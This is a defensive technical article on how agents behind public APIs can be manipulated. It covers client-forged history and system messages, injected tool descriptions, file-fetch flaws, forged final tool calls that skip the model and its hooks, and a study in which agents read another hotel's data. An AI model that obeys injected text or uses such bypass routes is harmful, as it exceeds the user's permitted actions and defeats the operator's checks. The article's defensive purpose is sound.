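# Exposing LLM agents through public APIs: keeping client input from changing what an agent may do

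## What a client sends to an agent and what the server must decide for itself

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. The model can only produce text, so the software treats part of that text as requests for actions, such as looking up an order, sending an email or paying a refund. Many companies offer agents through an API (application programming interface), an address on a server to which other programs send requests. The operator is the organisation that builds or runs the agent. The client is whatever sends the requests, which may be a browser, an app, a script or another agent.

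An operator who opens an API to the public cannot control what clients send. The company's own app may send well-formed requests, but anyone with an account can write a request by hand and put anything in any field. Some of this input has to influence the agent, or the agent would be useless. But the server must decide other matters for itself, above all who is asking and what the agent may do for that person.

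### The agent loop

A hypothetical furniture retailer has an agent that answers questions and files returns. The operator has given the agent three tools, which are functions the model may request: `search_products`, `get_order` and `file_return`. A customer, Dana, reports in the retailer's app that a leg of a new desk has cracked.

1. The app sends a request containing Dana's message to the agent's API.
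2. The runtime, which is the ordinary software around the model, assembles the model's input. First comes the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions. Descriptions of the three tools follow, then the message history (the record of earlier messages, tool calls and results), then Dana's new message. Each message carries a role, a label naming its supposed author: system, user, assistant or tool.
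3. The model reads all of this and produces either text or a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. One such pass is a model turn. Here the model asks for `get_order` with the number 5512.
4. The runtime runs the function against the retailer's order database.
5. The runtime adds the result to the history and gives the model the longer input. The model now asks for `file_return`, and the runtime runs that too. Steps 3 to 5 repeat for as long as the model keeps producing tool calls.
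6. The model writes a reply instead of a tool call, and the runtime sends it to the app.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model "never runs anything on its own". It emits a request, and other software decides what to do with it. This loop may repeat many times before Dana sees an answer. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's coding agent could make hundreds of tool calls. The runtime can refuse any of these calls.

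### Four kinds of influence

Suppose the retailer had built the most trusting API it could. Dana's request might then look like this, with a note on each part:

```
POST /returns-agent
Authorization: Bearer (login token signed by the retailer)

{
  // IDENTITY: who the client claims to be
  "customer_id": "C-2087",

  // SETTINGS: how the client wants the agent to run
  "settings": {
    "language": "en",
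    "tools": ["search_products", "get_order", "file_return"]
  },

  // HISTORY: what the client reports as having happened earlier
  "history": [
    { "role": "tool", "name": "get_order",
      "result": "Order 5512: oak desk, 240 euros, delivered 3 November" }
  ],

  // WORDS: the new message
  "message": "One leg of the desk is cracked. I'd like to return it."
}
```

Every operator has to accept the text a customer writes. The server can cap its length and confirm that it is text, but it can check little else, because a customer may have a legitimate reason to write almost anything.

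The history in the sample includes the result of an earlier order lookup. The runtime originally produced that result, but the client now sends it back and could have changed the price or date, or made up the whole entry. The model cannot detect this. Model providers deliberately accept history that the client has written or edited. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, earlier assistant messages need not come from the model, which lets a developer set up an example conversation. The same feature is a risk when a stranger writes the messages. Recent Claude models also accept a system message partway through a conversation, with the same authority as the system prompt, so a runtime that forwards client-written history must at least reject that role. Microsoft's safety guidance for its Agent Framework treats only the system role as trusted. It also equates restoring a saved session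 from an untrusted source with accepting untrusted input, since someone may have altered the roles.

Settings include the choice of model, the available tools, limits on the number of steps and sometimes the standing instructions. In OpenAI's Responses API, as Bolin describes it, the server writes the system message but the caller supplies the tools and the instructions. This is sensible when the caller is the operator, but a retailer that forwards a browser's request unchanged lets the public choose the tools and instructions. For a field such as `language`, the server should accept only values on an allowlist, which is a list of permitted values. The server should set the list of tools itself rather than take it from the client's request.

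Finally, the sample identifies who is making the request in both the login token and `customer_id`. Software can verify the token's digital signature, but `customer_id` is a string that anyone can type. *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hotels that takes a user's entitlements only from a token with a verified signature, and "never from any other part of the request". Its gateway removes any identity headers the client has added, in case later code would rely on them.

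A stricter retailer would therefore accept only the token, the new message, a language from a short list and perhaps a conversation number. Ordinary software can check or do without each of these except the message, which it has to let through.

### Who keeps the conversation

Whether a client can rewrite the conversation history depends on where it is stored. A stateless API stores no history between requests, so the client sends the full conversation every time. Anthropic's Messages API works this way by default, though a beta feature lets the server store a conversation until five minutes after the last request. OpenAI's documentation lets a developer either resend the full history or refer to a conversation stored by OpenAI, which includes the messages, tool calls and tool outputs. Bolin explains that OpenAI's coding agent resends its history, despite the growing volume of traffic, partly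 to serve customers who do not want their data retained.

Those are arrangements between an operator and the company that supplies the model. The trust boundary is the point at which data passes from a party the operator does not control to software that acts on it. Here, it is between Dana's app and the retailer's server. The choice of model API and the choice of what the app sends are independent. A retailer can use a stateless model API and still keep every conversation in its own database, so that the app sends only a conversation number and one new message. In some public designs, such as the AG-UI protocol, the client instead sends the whole conversation.

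When the server keeps the record, the operator reliably knows each entry's provenance, meaning which party or component produced it. The server still has to check that the conversation number belongs to Dana, or one customer could continue another's conversation. Storing Dana's earlier messages on the server establishes who wrote them but doesn't verify what they say.

### The goal

Write u for a user whose identity the server has verified, x for everything a client sends in that user's session, and A(u, x) for the set of actions the agent then takes. The operator fixes a set P(u) of permitted actions without reference to x. The security goal is:

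A(u, x) ⊆ P(u), for every u and every x.

For Dana, P(u) might contain searching the catalogue, reading Dana's orders, and filing a return for something Dana bought and received in the last 30 days. The refund could be at most the price paid and could go only to the card used for the purchase. P(u) contains no action on anybody else's order. Because the rules depend on the retailer's records, the set grows when a sofa is delivered and shrinks when a return goes through, but nothing Dana types can enlarge it.

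The requirement is demanding because it covers every x. The closest published statement is what Baig and colleagues call scope confinement, which means that a user's session can return only the database rows that the user is entitled to. They assume an attacker who completely controls the model, including its choice of tool and each argument. This strong assumption simplifies the argument, which then doesn't depend on the model behaving well. Suppose the runtime checks every proposed call before running it, using only u, the call itself and the operator's records. Then a call outside P(u) does not run, whatever text led the model to propose it.

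The same paper compares this with relying on the model's judgement. Its agents held credentials valid for several hotels while working for one of them, and received an ordinary-sounding business request that called for another hotel's figures. In one version, the tool took a hotel identifier as an argument and the server checked it against the credential. Agents attempted the read in 26 of 41 trials and got the data every time; the 15 trials without an attempt all involved three newer OpenAI models. In another version, the tool stayed the same and a written instruction told the agents to keep to their own hotel. None of the 33 trials leaked, but the 95% confidence interval still includes a failure rate of up to about 10%. The third version removed the identifier from the tool, so agents could not use it to name another hotel. Twelve trials still leaked data outside the tool because the test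 set-up had left the agent's scope where the agent could alter it, a gap that a signed credential closes.

For the retailer, neither the client nor the agent must be able to change P(u). P(u) must also be narrow, because a check against a credential that covers everyone's orders will approve a request for anyone's. So `get_order` should take an order number but no customer number, and the runtime should fill in the customer from the token.

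Popular toolkits for connecting models to tools leave this work to the developer. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three let an operator choose which tools the agent has, but none checks by default whether a particular call with particular values is allowed for this user. In a test with a mock payment system, LangChain's normal path changed a payout account to one the operator had never approved, while a small checking program placed in front of the tool refused the identical call. The checker at first had a bug that let an amount that was "not a number" pass the comparison with the ceiling. Code that enforces P(u) can be wrong, but once someone finds a mistake, a developer can fix it permanently.

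Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a version of the same check as a gateway between agents and tools. *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses an online retailer's service agent as its example and recommends treating the model as an untrusted actor. The gateway refuses everything unless a rule permits it. A rule can check facts from the login token, which the model cannot alter, and limit the arguments in the model's tool call to allowed values. A sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* lets one named user process refunds of "$500 or less". The printed rule tests for amounts below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500, but anyone can find this error by reading a single line.

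The guarantee holds only if every route to the tools passes through the check and the records the check relies on are right. *Agenra* (2026), a research language for such rules with formal proofs for its checking core, aims to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately. But if a company directory returns the wrong address, the checker will correctly apply its rule to the wrong address. *Agenra* also counts an approved attempt against the user's quota when the outcome is unknown. This is sensible for refunds, because a payment can succeed even when the payment system's reply fails.

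An agent that meets this goal can still make bad decisions. Dana may persuade it to accept the return of a desk whose leg Dana broke, and that return is inside P(u). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares the agent to a human support worker who gives refunds and sometimes believes a false story. Employers have long limited this risk by capping how much one worker can pay out.

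### Why the same guarantee is not available for words

Controlling what the agent says is a weaker goal, and operators have much weaker ways to achieve it. If the agent tells Dana that the retailer accepts returns for ten years, no tool has run and nothing has left P(u), but the retailer may still have a problem. Mellafe Zuvic notes that the checker in that study does not constrain text returned to a user.

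Software can solve some parts of the problem. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a filter comparing each reply with a fixed list of secret values let none of them through in 15,000 attacks. This worked because the list was finite, but nobody can list every misleading sentence about a returns policy. Reading is also an action, so P(u) indirectly protects other customers' data, because an agent cannot repeat an order that the runtime never fetched. When other software acts on a reply, such as a browser displaying it as a web page, Microsoft advises developers to validate and clean the text first.

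SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, and its fix relies on a separation between commands and data that models lack. If a shop pastes a customer's text into a database command, the database may run part of that text as a command. With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with an empty slot, such as `SELECT status FROM orders WHERE number = ?`, and supplies the customer's text separately, so the database treats that text as a value. Willison (2025) calls systems that use this technique correctly "100% protected" and argues that a 99% effective defence would have left every activity that relies on these databases unsafe.

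A language model has no separate slot for client input. Before the model reads anything, software converts the system prompt, Dana's message, the tool results and the role labels between them into a single sequence of tokens, numbers that stand for pieces of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre writes that inside the model there are no data and no instructions, "only ever 'next token'". This makes prompt injection possible, in which text makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend it to follow. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with less authority tricks into using its authority for them.

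Role labels are supposed to supply the missing boundary, and developers train models to respect them. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how far models do so. They trained small classifiers on models' internal states, using identical text under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. For injected text, the classifiers' predictions matched the role the text imitated rather than its actual label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

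*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same way and have no enforced separation between them. *The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) covers filters that rewrite a prompt before the model sees it. It proves that no such filter can make every output safe if it is also continuous (small changes to the prompt cause only small changes to the filtered version) and preserves the model's usefulness. Neither proof rules out a future model with separate channels for instructions and data, and Bhatt and colleagues expressly leave room for better training. Training and filters lower the failure rate of the models that operators can deploy today, but an operator who wants a guarantee has to enforce it on the agent's actions.

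### The client and the third party

People other than Dana can also get text into the model's input. If `search_products` returns customer reviews, that text can come from a reviewer who has never called the API. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes direct injection, where the user enters the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text is in a web page, document or tool result that the agent retrieves. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for text from third parties, while *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for both.

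P(u) protects better against a malicious client than against a malicious reviewer. A malicious client can gain at most what P(u) already allowed that client to do. A malicious reviewer who takes over Dana's session might have the agent return a desk that Dana wants to keep. The check would allow the return because it is within P(u), even though it harms Dana. Preventing this requires either information about whose text prompted the call or Dana's confirmation before the return goes through.

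For an agent behind a public API, though, the client is the main concern. A client takes part in every request and can try again as often as the operator permits. A careless API also lets the client supply history, settings and identity, whereas the reviewer can supply only text. David C relays a rule of thumb from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the agent should have almost no privileges when it processes the reviewer's text and P(u) when it processes Dana's input.

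## AG-UI: a protocol in which the client sends the whole conversation

AG-UI (the Agent-User Interaction Protocol) is an open standard for communication between an agent and the app in which a person uses it. It began as an internal tool at CopilotKit, a company that makes software for adding agents to apps (Tarbert, 2025, *AG-UI Is Redefining the Agent–User Interaction Layer*). Version 1.0 came out on 30 September 2026. According to CopilotKit's *Introducing AG-UI 1.0*, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have adopted the protocol, and most agent frameworks (libraries for building agents) support it.

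An agent's answer arrives in pieces, with tool calls in between. Before AG-UI, each framework sent these pieces in its own format, so an app written for one framework could not read the output of another. With AG-UI, the app sends one request and the server returns a stream of standard events, such as the start of a run, a tool call or new text. Most of the specification covers these events. The security problem is that the client writes the request, which contains the entire conversation so far.

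### What the request contains

If the furniture retailer used AG-UI, Dana's complaint about the desk might arrive like this, slightly shortened:

```
{
  "threadId": "thread-81",
  "runId": "run-2",
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user",      "content": "What did I order last month?" },
    { "role": "assistant", "toolCalls": [ get_order, 5512 ] },
    { "role": "tool",      "content": "Oak desk, 240 euros, delivered 3 November" },
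    { "role": "assistant", "content": "You ordered an oak desk." },
    { "role": "user",      "content": "One leg is cracked. I'd like to return it." }
  ],
  "tools":   [ { "name": "pick_photo",
                 "description": "Ask the customer to choose a photo" } ],
  "context": [ { "description": "Page the customer is viewing",
                 "value": "Order 5512" } ],
  "state":   { "return_form": { "order": 5512, "reason": "damaged" } },
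  "forwardedProps": { "theme": "dark" }
}
```

The `threadId` identifies the conversation and the `runId` identifies this exchange. The `messages` field holds the history, and AG-UI's *Types* allows seven roles in it, including system and developer, which normally mark the operator's instructions. AG-UI's specification requires the server to treat this list as the complete history, because the protocol provides no other way to send earlier turns. A message can also include images and documents as data, as a web address or, since version 1.0, as a handle for a file that the model provider already holds.

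The `tools` field lists functions that the app itself offers. Dana's phone can open a photo picker, so the model may call that function and the app will run it. The retailer's own tools, such as `file_return`, belong in the server's configuration. The `context` field holds background information for the model, and `state` holds data that the app and the agent both update, such as a partly completed return form. Anything else can go in `forwardedProps`, whose contents the protocol doesn't define. The `resume` field carries the user's answer when the agent has paused to ask a question.

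### What a malicious client could change

Microsoft's security guidance for AG-UI describes five injection routes, one for each main field. If the retailer had connected its agent directly to the internet, Dana could have written the whole request by hand.

**Messages.** Dana could add a system message announcing a longer returns period, and the model might follow it as if it came from the retailer. Dana could also invent an assistant message in which the agent agreed to a refund, or change the desk's price in the tool result to 2,400 euros. The damage from a false price depends on how the retailer wrote `file_return`. If the function looks up the price itself, the false price affects only the model's reasoning and replies. If the function accepts an amount from the model, Dana may receive the extra money.

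**Tools.** The model reads the description of every tool, so a client can hide instructions in one. When the model calls a client's tool, the client receives the arguments. Microsoft's example is a tool whose description asks for all available user IDs. A similar tool running in Dana's app has no access to the retailer's database, but the retailer's agent might pass it the system prompt or staff notes from an order record.

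**State.** Instructions hidden in the return form can influence the model, as a message can. A worse problem arises if the retailer's own code trusts the form. If `file_return` takes the customer number or the refund limit from `state`, Dana can change either by editing the request, without having to persuade the model.

The specification recommends making every `context` entry available to the model and mentions the system prompt as one place to put it. Doing so can conflict with Oracle's *Security Considerations* for Agent Spec, a format for describing agents, which advises developers to avoid inserting user-provided text directly into system prompts. A retailer that put Dana's `context` in the system prompt would give Dana's words the same standing as its own instructions.

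**Forwarded properties.** The `theme` value is harmless, but the effect of `forwardedProps` depends entirely on the code that reads it. If the retailer's server took the model name or a discount rate from this field, Dana could set those too.

Microsoft considers messages and state the main routes for prompt injection. None of the five fields can enlarge P(u), Dana's permitted actions, as long as the runtime's check on tool calls doesn't rely on any of them. State and forwarded properties are the most likely to end up in that check, because developers write ordinary code that reads them.

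### A trusted server in between

Microsoft's main recommendation is to keep browsers and mobile apps away from the AG-UI server altogether. The operator places a trusted frontend server between them, which accepts a few well-defined inputs and writes the AG-UI request itself. For the retailer, this could work as follows:

1. Dana's app sends a login token, a conversation number and the new message.
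2. The frontend server verifies the token and confirms that the conversation belongs to Dana.
3. It puts Dana's text in a message with the user role, whatever the text contains.
4. It fills in the tools, state, context and forwarded properties from its own code and records.
5. It sends the finished request to the AG-UI server, which accepts requests from nowhere else.

Dana can no longer write a system message or define a tool. The text of the message can still be used for prompt injection, and Microsoft only refers developers to existing best practice for handling that.

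Microsoft's list of the frontend server's duties also omits storing the conversation, yet the server has to get the earlier assistant messages and tool results from somewhere. If it copies them from the browser, it will pass on any forgeries, and the AG-UI server will trust them because they came from the frontend server. The frontend server therefore has to keep its own record, so that it can send a complete history with every request, as the protocol requires, without relying on Dana for any of it.

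A middle server that checks the login and forwards the rest unchanged would leave all five routes open. Hosting services have the same limit. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime now supports the AG-UI protocol* (2026) announced a service that handles authentication, session isolation and scaling for AG-UI servers. The service can verify that a request came from Dana's account and keep Dana's session apart from other people's, but it can't verify that the agent offered Dana a refund yesterday.

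### Pydantic AI's defaults

Some developers will connect clients directly anyway. Pydantic AI, a Python agent framework, therefore cleans incoming requests by default. Pydantic's *Overview* of the adapters that translate AG-UI and a similar protocol from the company Vercel gives developers much the same advice as Microsoft: treat the adapter as an internal service and run it behind a login check. It then lists four protections for messages that come from the client:

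- The adapter removes system prompts and substitutes the one the operator configured.
- If the history ends with a tool call that has no result, the adapter drops the call. Otherwise the runtime might carry out a call that the model never made.
- The adapter accepts only file addresses that begin with `http` or `https`. An address for a cloud storage service could make the model provider fetch a file using the operator's own cloud permissions.
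- The adapter resets a setting with which a message could make the operator's server download a file itself.

These defaults stop Dana from replacing the retailer's instructions, but they let a false history through. The adapter keeps invented assistant messages. It drops tool calls only when they have no result, so an invented call also gets through if Dana supplies one. The false history about the 2,400-euro desk would therefore reach the model. The framework also passes the client's tools to the agent. It can check that `state` has the right structure, but this check would not catch another customer's number, which has the same structure as Dana's.

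To ensure that earlier turns are genuine, Pydantic recommends storing the history on the server and passing it to the adapter through the `message_history` parameter. The adapter treats anything in this parameter as coming from the operator's own storage and does not clean it. A developer who copied the browser's messages into it would lose the four protections.

### Files fetched with the server's own access

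The two restrictions on files address a danger that Pydantic AI's users faced twice in 2026. In both cases, a client could name a file in a message, and software with the operator's privileges would fetch it. Both flaws are listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-25580* (2026), dated 6 February, describes a server-side request forgery flaw in Pydantic AI, which let an attacker make a server send requests to places the attacker could not reach. A message could contain the web address of an image, recording, video or document, and Pydantic AI would download the file. According to Safety's *PyPI* (2026), the download function did not check that the address led to the public internet. A client could therefore point it at the operator's internal network, or at the metadata service from which a cloud server can obtain its own credentials. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2980*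 (2026), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 8.6 out of 10. The flaw affected versions from 0.0.26 up to the fix in 1.56.0, but only in applications that accepted message history from outside. The US cybersecurity agency CISA had recorded no exploitation by 9 February, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-25580*.

The framework now blocks private and internal addresses unless the developer permits them, but the first repair was incomplete. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2978* (2026) explains that when a developer permitted internal downloads, a separate block on the metadata service still applied, but a client could evade it by writing the service's address in a different notation. OSV rates this flaw 6.8 (medium). Any list of forbidden addresses has this weakness, because the code must recognise every way of writing each one. The retailer could avoid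 the problem by refusing web addresses from clients and accepting photos only through its own upload page.

The later flaw, CVE-2026-54249, involved files that an operator uploads to its model provider or to cloud storage and refers to by an identifier instead of an ordinary web address. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3693* (2026), Pydantic AI checked web addresses in client messages against an allowlist but forwarded these identifiers unchecked. The provider then fetched the file using the operator's credentials. In the retailer's case, Dana could have sent the identifier of a photo that another customer had uploaded and asked the agent to describe it.

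This flaw affected versions 1.65.0 to 1.105.0 and the beta versions 2.0.0b1 to 2.0.0b5. OSV rates it 6.8, which differs from February's rating only in the component for attack difficulty. An attacker needs a valid file identifier, but some applications use guessable ones, according to OSV. Pydantic released the fixed versions, 1.106.0 and 2.0.0b6, on 4 June 2026, and the CVE entry followed on 29 July, according to Wiz's *CVE-2026-54249*. Operators who cannot upgrade can strip the identifiers from incoming messages or stop accepting history from clients. Newer versions ignore file identifiers from clients unless the developer turns on `allow_uploaded_files`.

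Neither attack requires the model to call a tool. Other software fetches the file for the model to read, so a check on tool calls doesn't cover the request. The operator therefore has to check ownership here as it would in `get_order`. Other frameworks now also face this problem, because AG-UI 1.0 made provider file handles a standard part of messages. AG-UI's rules require a server to give the handle to the provider or leave the file out, but they don't require it to check whose file it is.

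### Prompts and settings in other frameworks

The protocol lets each framework decide how to treat instructions and settings, and frameworks vary widely. The most permissive example is Tirea, which adds its own fields to the standard request. According to Tirea's *AG-UI Protocol*, a request can include a `model` and a `systemPrompt`, and both override the agent's defaults for that run. This would be convenient for a developer testing an agent, but on a public endpoint it would let Dana replace the retailer's instructions simply by setting `systemPrompt`. The operator would have to remove both fields from incoming requests first.

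Tuzlak (2026) explains in *TanStack AI now fully speaks AG-UI* that TanStack AI, a toolkit for web developers, converts messages with the developer role into system messages. A client can also send its choice of provider, model or temperature (how random the output is) in `forwardedProps`, but this has no effect unless the developer's code uses it. For production, TanStack recommends a helper function that rejects any request that is not valid AG-UI. This check does not block system messages written by a client, because they are valid AG-UI.

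Other frameworks handle identity more carefully. AG2's *Backend deep dive* shows developers how to verify a signed token and pass the user to the tools through the `dependencies` channel, which the client can neither read nor write. The similar-looking `variables` channel is unsuitable for secrets because AG2 sends its contents to the client with the shared state. AG2 also drops any client-defined tool that has the same name as a server tool. Agno accepts a user ID in `forwardedProps` only as a label for anonymous visitors, and a verified identity takes precedence over it. Agno also resumes a paused run with a client's tool result only if the result matches what the server has stored about that run.

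These differences matter to an operator who changes frameworks. The same request from Dana's app would work with any of them, but a `systemPrompt` field that one server ignores could let a client take control of the agent on another.

### Easy to expose

The first design principle in an early draft of the 1.0 specification is that agents should be "extremely easy to expose". The frameworks have achieved this. In Pydantic's older guide, *Agent User Interaction (AG-UI) Protocol*, one line, `app = agent.to_ag_ui()`, turns an agent into a working web application.

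That line leaves no good place for the customer's identity. A Pydantic AI developer normally gives tools the current user through an object called `deps`, but the one-line version uses the same `deps` for every request. Only the `state` part changes, and the client writes it. A developer who needed a customer number for `get_order` might well take it from `state`. The guide also describes a slightly longer method, in which the developer writes the function that receives each request and can supply different `deps` for each verified user. Pydantic's newer documentation shows the longer method.

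Microsoft warns against direct exposure in its security guidance, but Roth (2026), in *AG-UI Protocol now has a first-class .NET SDK*, presents a Microsoft toolkit that turns an agent into an endpoint with a short piece of code. The sample passes the messages and options from the request to the model without a login check. This would be reasonable for a server that only a trusted frontend can reach, but the code would look the same on a server open to everyone, because the protection is in the network settings, which the sample does not show. Frameworks could reduce the risk by requiring developers to supply a function that returns the verified user before a public endpoint can start.

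### Who should hold the history

Letting the client hold the conversation has advantages. The operator doesn't need a session database or rules for deleting old sessions. Any copy of the server can answer any request, and a restart loses nothing. The operator also can't leak stored conversations, because it doesn't keep any.

Supporters of AG-UI put more emphasis on interchangeable parts. *Introducing AG-UI* says developers can use CopilotKit's interface components with any AG-UI source, and Tuzlak makes a similar case for TanStack's client. This benefit depends much less on who holds the conversation history. A server can accept the standard request, use only the newest user message and return standard events, without any change to the app. This arguably breaks the rule that the client's list is the complete history, but keeping the history on a trusted frontend server avoids that objection.

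When the server stores conversations, it has to control who can use a conversation number, because the number gives access to the stored messages. Microsoft advises operators to generate these numbers on the server from secure random values and to verify who owns a session before processing a request. The ownership check is needed even when the numbers are random, since a number can leak through a log or a shared link. Tirea's server, for example, has an address that returns all the messages in a given thread. Its documentation lists errors for missing numbers and unknown agents but not for a thread that belongs to somebody else, so an operator should confirm that ownership is checked somewhere. The database needs protection too, because anyone who can write to it can forge the history just as a client could. Microsoft lists chat history storage among an agent's trust boundaries.

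Client-held history also makes confidentiality harder, because the client must receive the whole conversation, including tool results, before it can send it back. AG-UI's specification therefore advises servers not to put secrets in messages or state. Pydantic lets developers mark a tool as private or redacted, so that the client receives nothing or a placeholder. But Dana's app can't send back a result it never received, so the agent loses that result by the next turn unless the server keeps a copy.

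As a compromise, the server could sign the history before sending it to the client and reject any version that had changed. The signature would have to cover the whole sequence, or a client could still delete or reorder entries. The server would also have to keep track of the latest version, or a client could send back an old copy with a valid signature. AG-UI already has fields for encrypted values that the client stores and returns unread, but its specification describes them as a way to preserve model providers' reasoning data.

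Letting the client hold the history is sensible for an agent that answers questions from public information, because a user who forges the conversation mostly misleads themselves. But users of an agent that pays refunds have a reason to lie about what happened earlier. CopilotKit made stored conversations a focus of a major update in December 2025 (Tarbert, 2025, *CopilotKit v1.50 Release Announcement*). The retailer already keeps a database of Dana's orders, so storing Dana's conversations alongside them would add little work.

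## Tool calls written by the client instead of the model

A client that writes its own history can mislead the model with false results, but the model still decides what to do next. In 2026, vendors disclosed a more direct flaw in several agent runtimes. A client could put a tool call in its request, and the runtime would run it without calling the model first, because it never checked that the model had produced the call.

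### How a runtime can skip the model

When a model asks for a tool, the runtime adds the request to the message history and then runs the tool. If the server stops between these two steps, the saved history ends with a tool call that has no result. A runtime that later loads this history can save a model turn by running the waiting call immediately. The Python version of Strands Agents, AWS's open-source library for building agents, has a shortcut of this kind:

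1. The runtime looks at the last message in the history.
2. If that message contains a tool call, the runtime runs the tool and adds the result to the history.
3. Otherwise, the runtime gives the history to the model.

This is safe as long as only the runtime writes the history. If the furniture retailer accepted history from Dana's app, Dana could add a `file_return` call at the end of it and choose the order and the amount. The runtime would then run the call at step 2.

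The system prompt and the model's training have no effect on a forged tool call, because the runtime executes the call before any model reads it. Even a model that would refuse every suspicious refund learns of a forged one only afterwards. Filters that screen the model's input and output also miss the call if they run only during a model turn. A forged call works every time until somebody fixes the runtime, whereas prompt injection has to persuade a model and often fails.

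### Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

AWS sells a managed "harness" for running agents. The operator picks a model, tools and instructions, and AWS runs the agent loop. When the harness launched, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that it was built on Strands Agents. Clients send messages to the harness through the InvokeHarness API.

AWS's bulletin *CVE-2026-18830*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a flaw in this API. If the most recent message in a request contained a tool call, the loop could run the named tool directly, bypassing the model and the security controls attached to it. AWS credits Aviyam Ivgi and Hedi Ingber with reporting the flaw. They presented it with related findings at Black Hat under the name CoreBreak, according to trackr.live's *CoreBreak*, a security practitioner's analysis. The analysis rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10 and reports finding no public evidence that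 anyone had exploited it.

Only an authenticated user could exploit the flaw, but the operator decided whether that included the public. According to AWS's *Security and access controls*, a caller needs either AWS credentials or, if the operator has set this up, a signed login token. If the retailer let Dana's app call the harness with a login token, Dana was an authenticated user. If only the retailer's server could call the harness, and it passed on Dana's message as plain text, Dana could not have supplied a tool call. If the server instead forwarded Dana's whole request unchanged, Dana could have supplied one, just as with direct access.

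The attacker could call only the tools on that particular harness. This limit would not have helped the retailer much, because its agent needs `file_return` and the attacker could choose the arguments. A harness can also have a built-in shell tool, which runs operating-system commands. AWS runs each session in its own small virtual machine, so these commands could not reach another customer's session. However, any code inside the machine can obtain the credentials of the agent's AWS role, according to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*. The damage an attacker could do through the shell therefore depended on the permissions the operator had given that role.

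AWS fixed the service by 31 July. The server now rejects any request whose final message contains a tool call, regardless of the tool, before the request reaches the agent loop. Customers did not have to do anything. Google and Vercel also fixed related flaws in their agent software in July, according to trackr.live.

### Pydantic AI checked the wrong message

Pydantic AI already had a defence against this attack. As part of the default cleaning of client messages, its adapters drop a tool call at the end of the history if the call has no result. NVD's *CVE-2026-65975 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes how a mistake in the order of operations defeated it:

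1. The adapter worked out the position at which it would look for an unfinished tool call.
2. It cleaned the messages and dropped any that had nothing left in them.
3. It looked for the unfinished call at the position from step 1.

If step 2 dropped the last message, the message before it became the last one. Nothing had checked that message for an unfinished tool call, and the runtime acts on whatever message is last. One cleaning rule therefore exposed a tool call that another rule was supposed to remove. Each rule could have passed its own test, because the fault appeared only when they ran together.

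A client could use this to run a tool on the server with arguments it chose, though tools that required approval did not run automatically. The flaw mattered most for applications that put their permission check in a hook, a function that runs just before or after each model turn. Without a model turn, the hook never ran. For example, an application could have paid a large refund even if the developer had written a correct rule against it in such a hook.

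OSV's *CVE-2026-65975* (2026) rates the flaw 6.5 (medium), while AWS rates it 8.6 on a newer version of the severity scale. The flaw affected versions from 1.88.0 until the fix in 1.107.1, and from 2.0.0b1 until the fix in 2.5.0. An operator who had installed 1.106.0 in June to fix the file identifier flaw was therefore still vulnerable to this one.

The general remedy is to finish all changes to the history before checking the exact list of messages that the runtime will use. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* warns developers about a similar mistake. If their code deletes a final message that contains only a tool call, the message before it may also contain only a tool call, so the code must repeat the check until the last message has no tool calls. Rejecting the whole request, as AWS does, is simpler because there is no shortened list to check again. But a legitimate app might send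 an unfinished call after losing its connection, and rejecting the request would then stop the conversation.

### Langroid did not check the sender

AWS's harness and Pydantic AI represent tool calls as structured blocks, separate from ordinary text. Langroid, another Python agent framework, could also find tool calls by searching a message's text for data in the right format. According to SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-54771*, Langroid searched users' messages the same way it searched the model's. Anyone who could chat with the agent could run one of its tools by typing text in that format.

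Langroid has a setting that lets an agent handle a tool without telling the model to use it. Developers expected this to stop users from calling the tool, but it only changed the model's instructions. Langroid recorded who sent each message but didn't check the sender before running a tool, so users could run the tool by writing the call in a message. Version 0.65.3 added that check, and tool calls in users' messages no longer run.

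An API that accepted only text would not have prevented this attack, because the forged call was text. The operator also has to make sure that no later code turns a client's text into a tool call. Even after the repair, a user might persuade the model to write the same call. That would be ordinary prompt injection, which a sender check can't stop because the model would be the call's sender.

### Who should do the checking

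AWS fixed its managed service but left the Strands Agents library's behaviour unchanged and documented that an agent treats its message history as trusted input. The Python library also treats any non-string input from a developer as trusted, and a tool call in the last message runs without a model turn. Developers must therefore build the history from their own application's records.

There is a good argument for this division of work. A library receives a list of messages from the program that contains it and can't determine whether the list came from a private database or a stranger's browser, but the developer can. An application that restores a saved conversation may also need the library to finish a waiting call, so banning such calls would break a legitimate use. trackr.live likewise describes the shortcut as a way to resume work that becomes a vulnerability only when the application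 lets a caller's content into the history.

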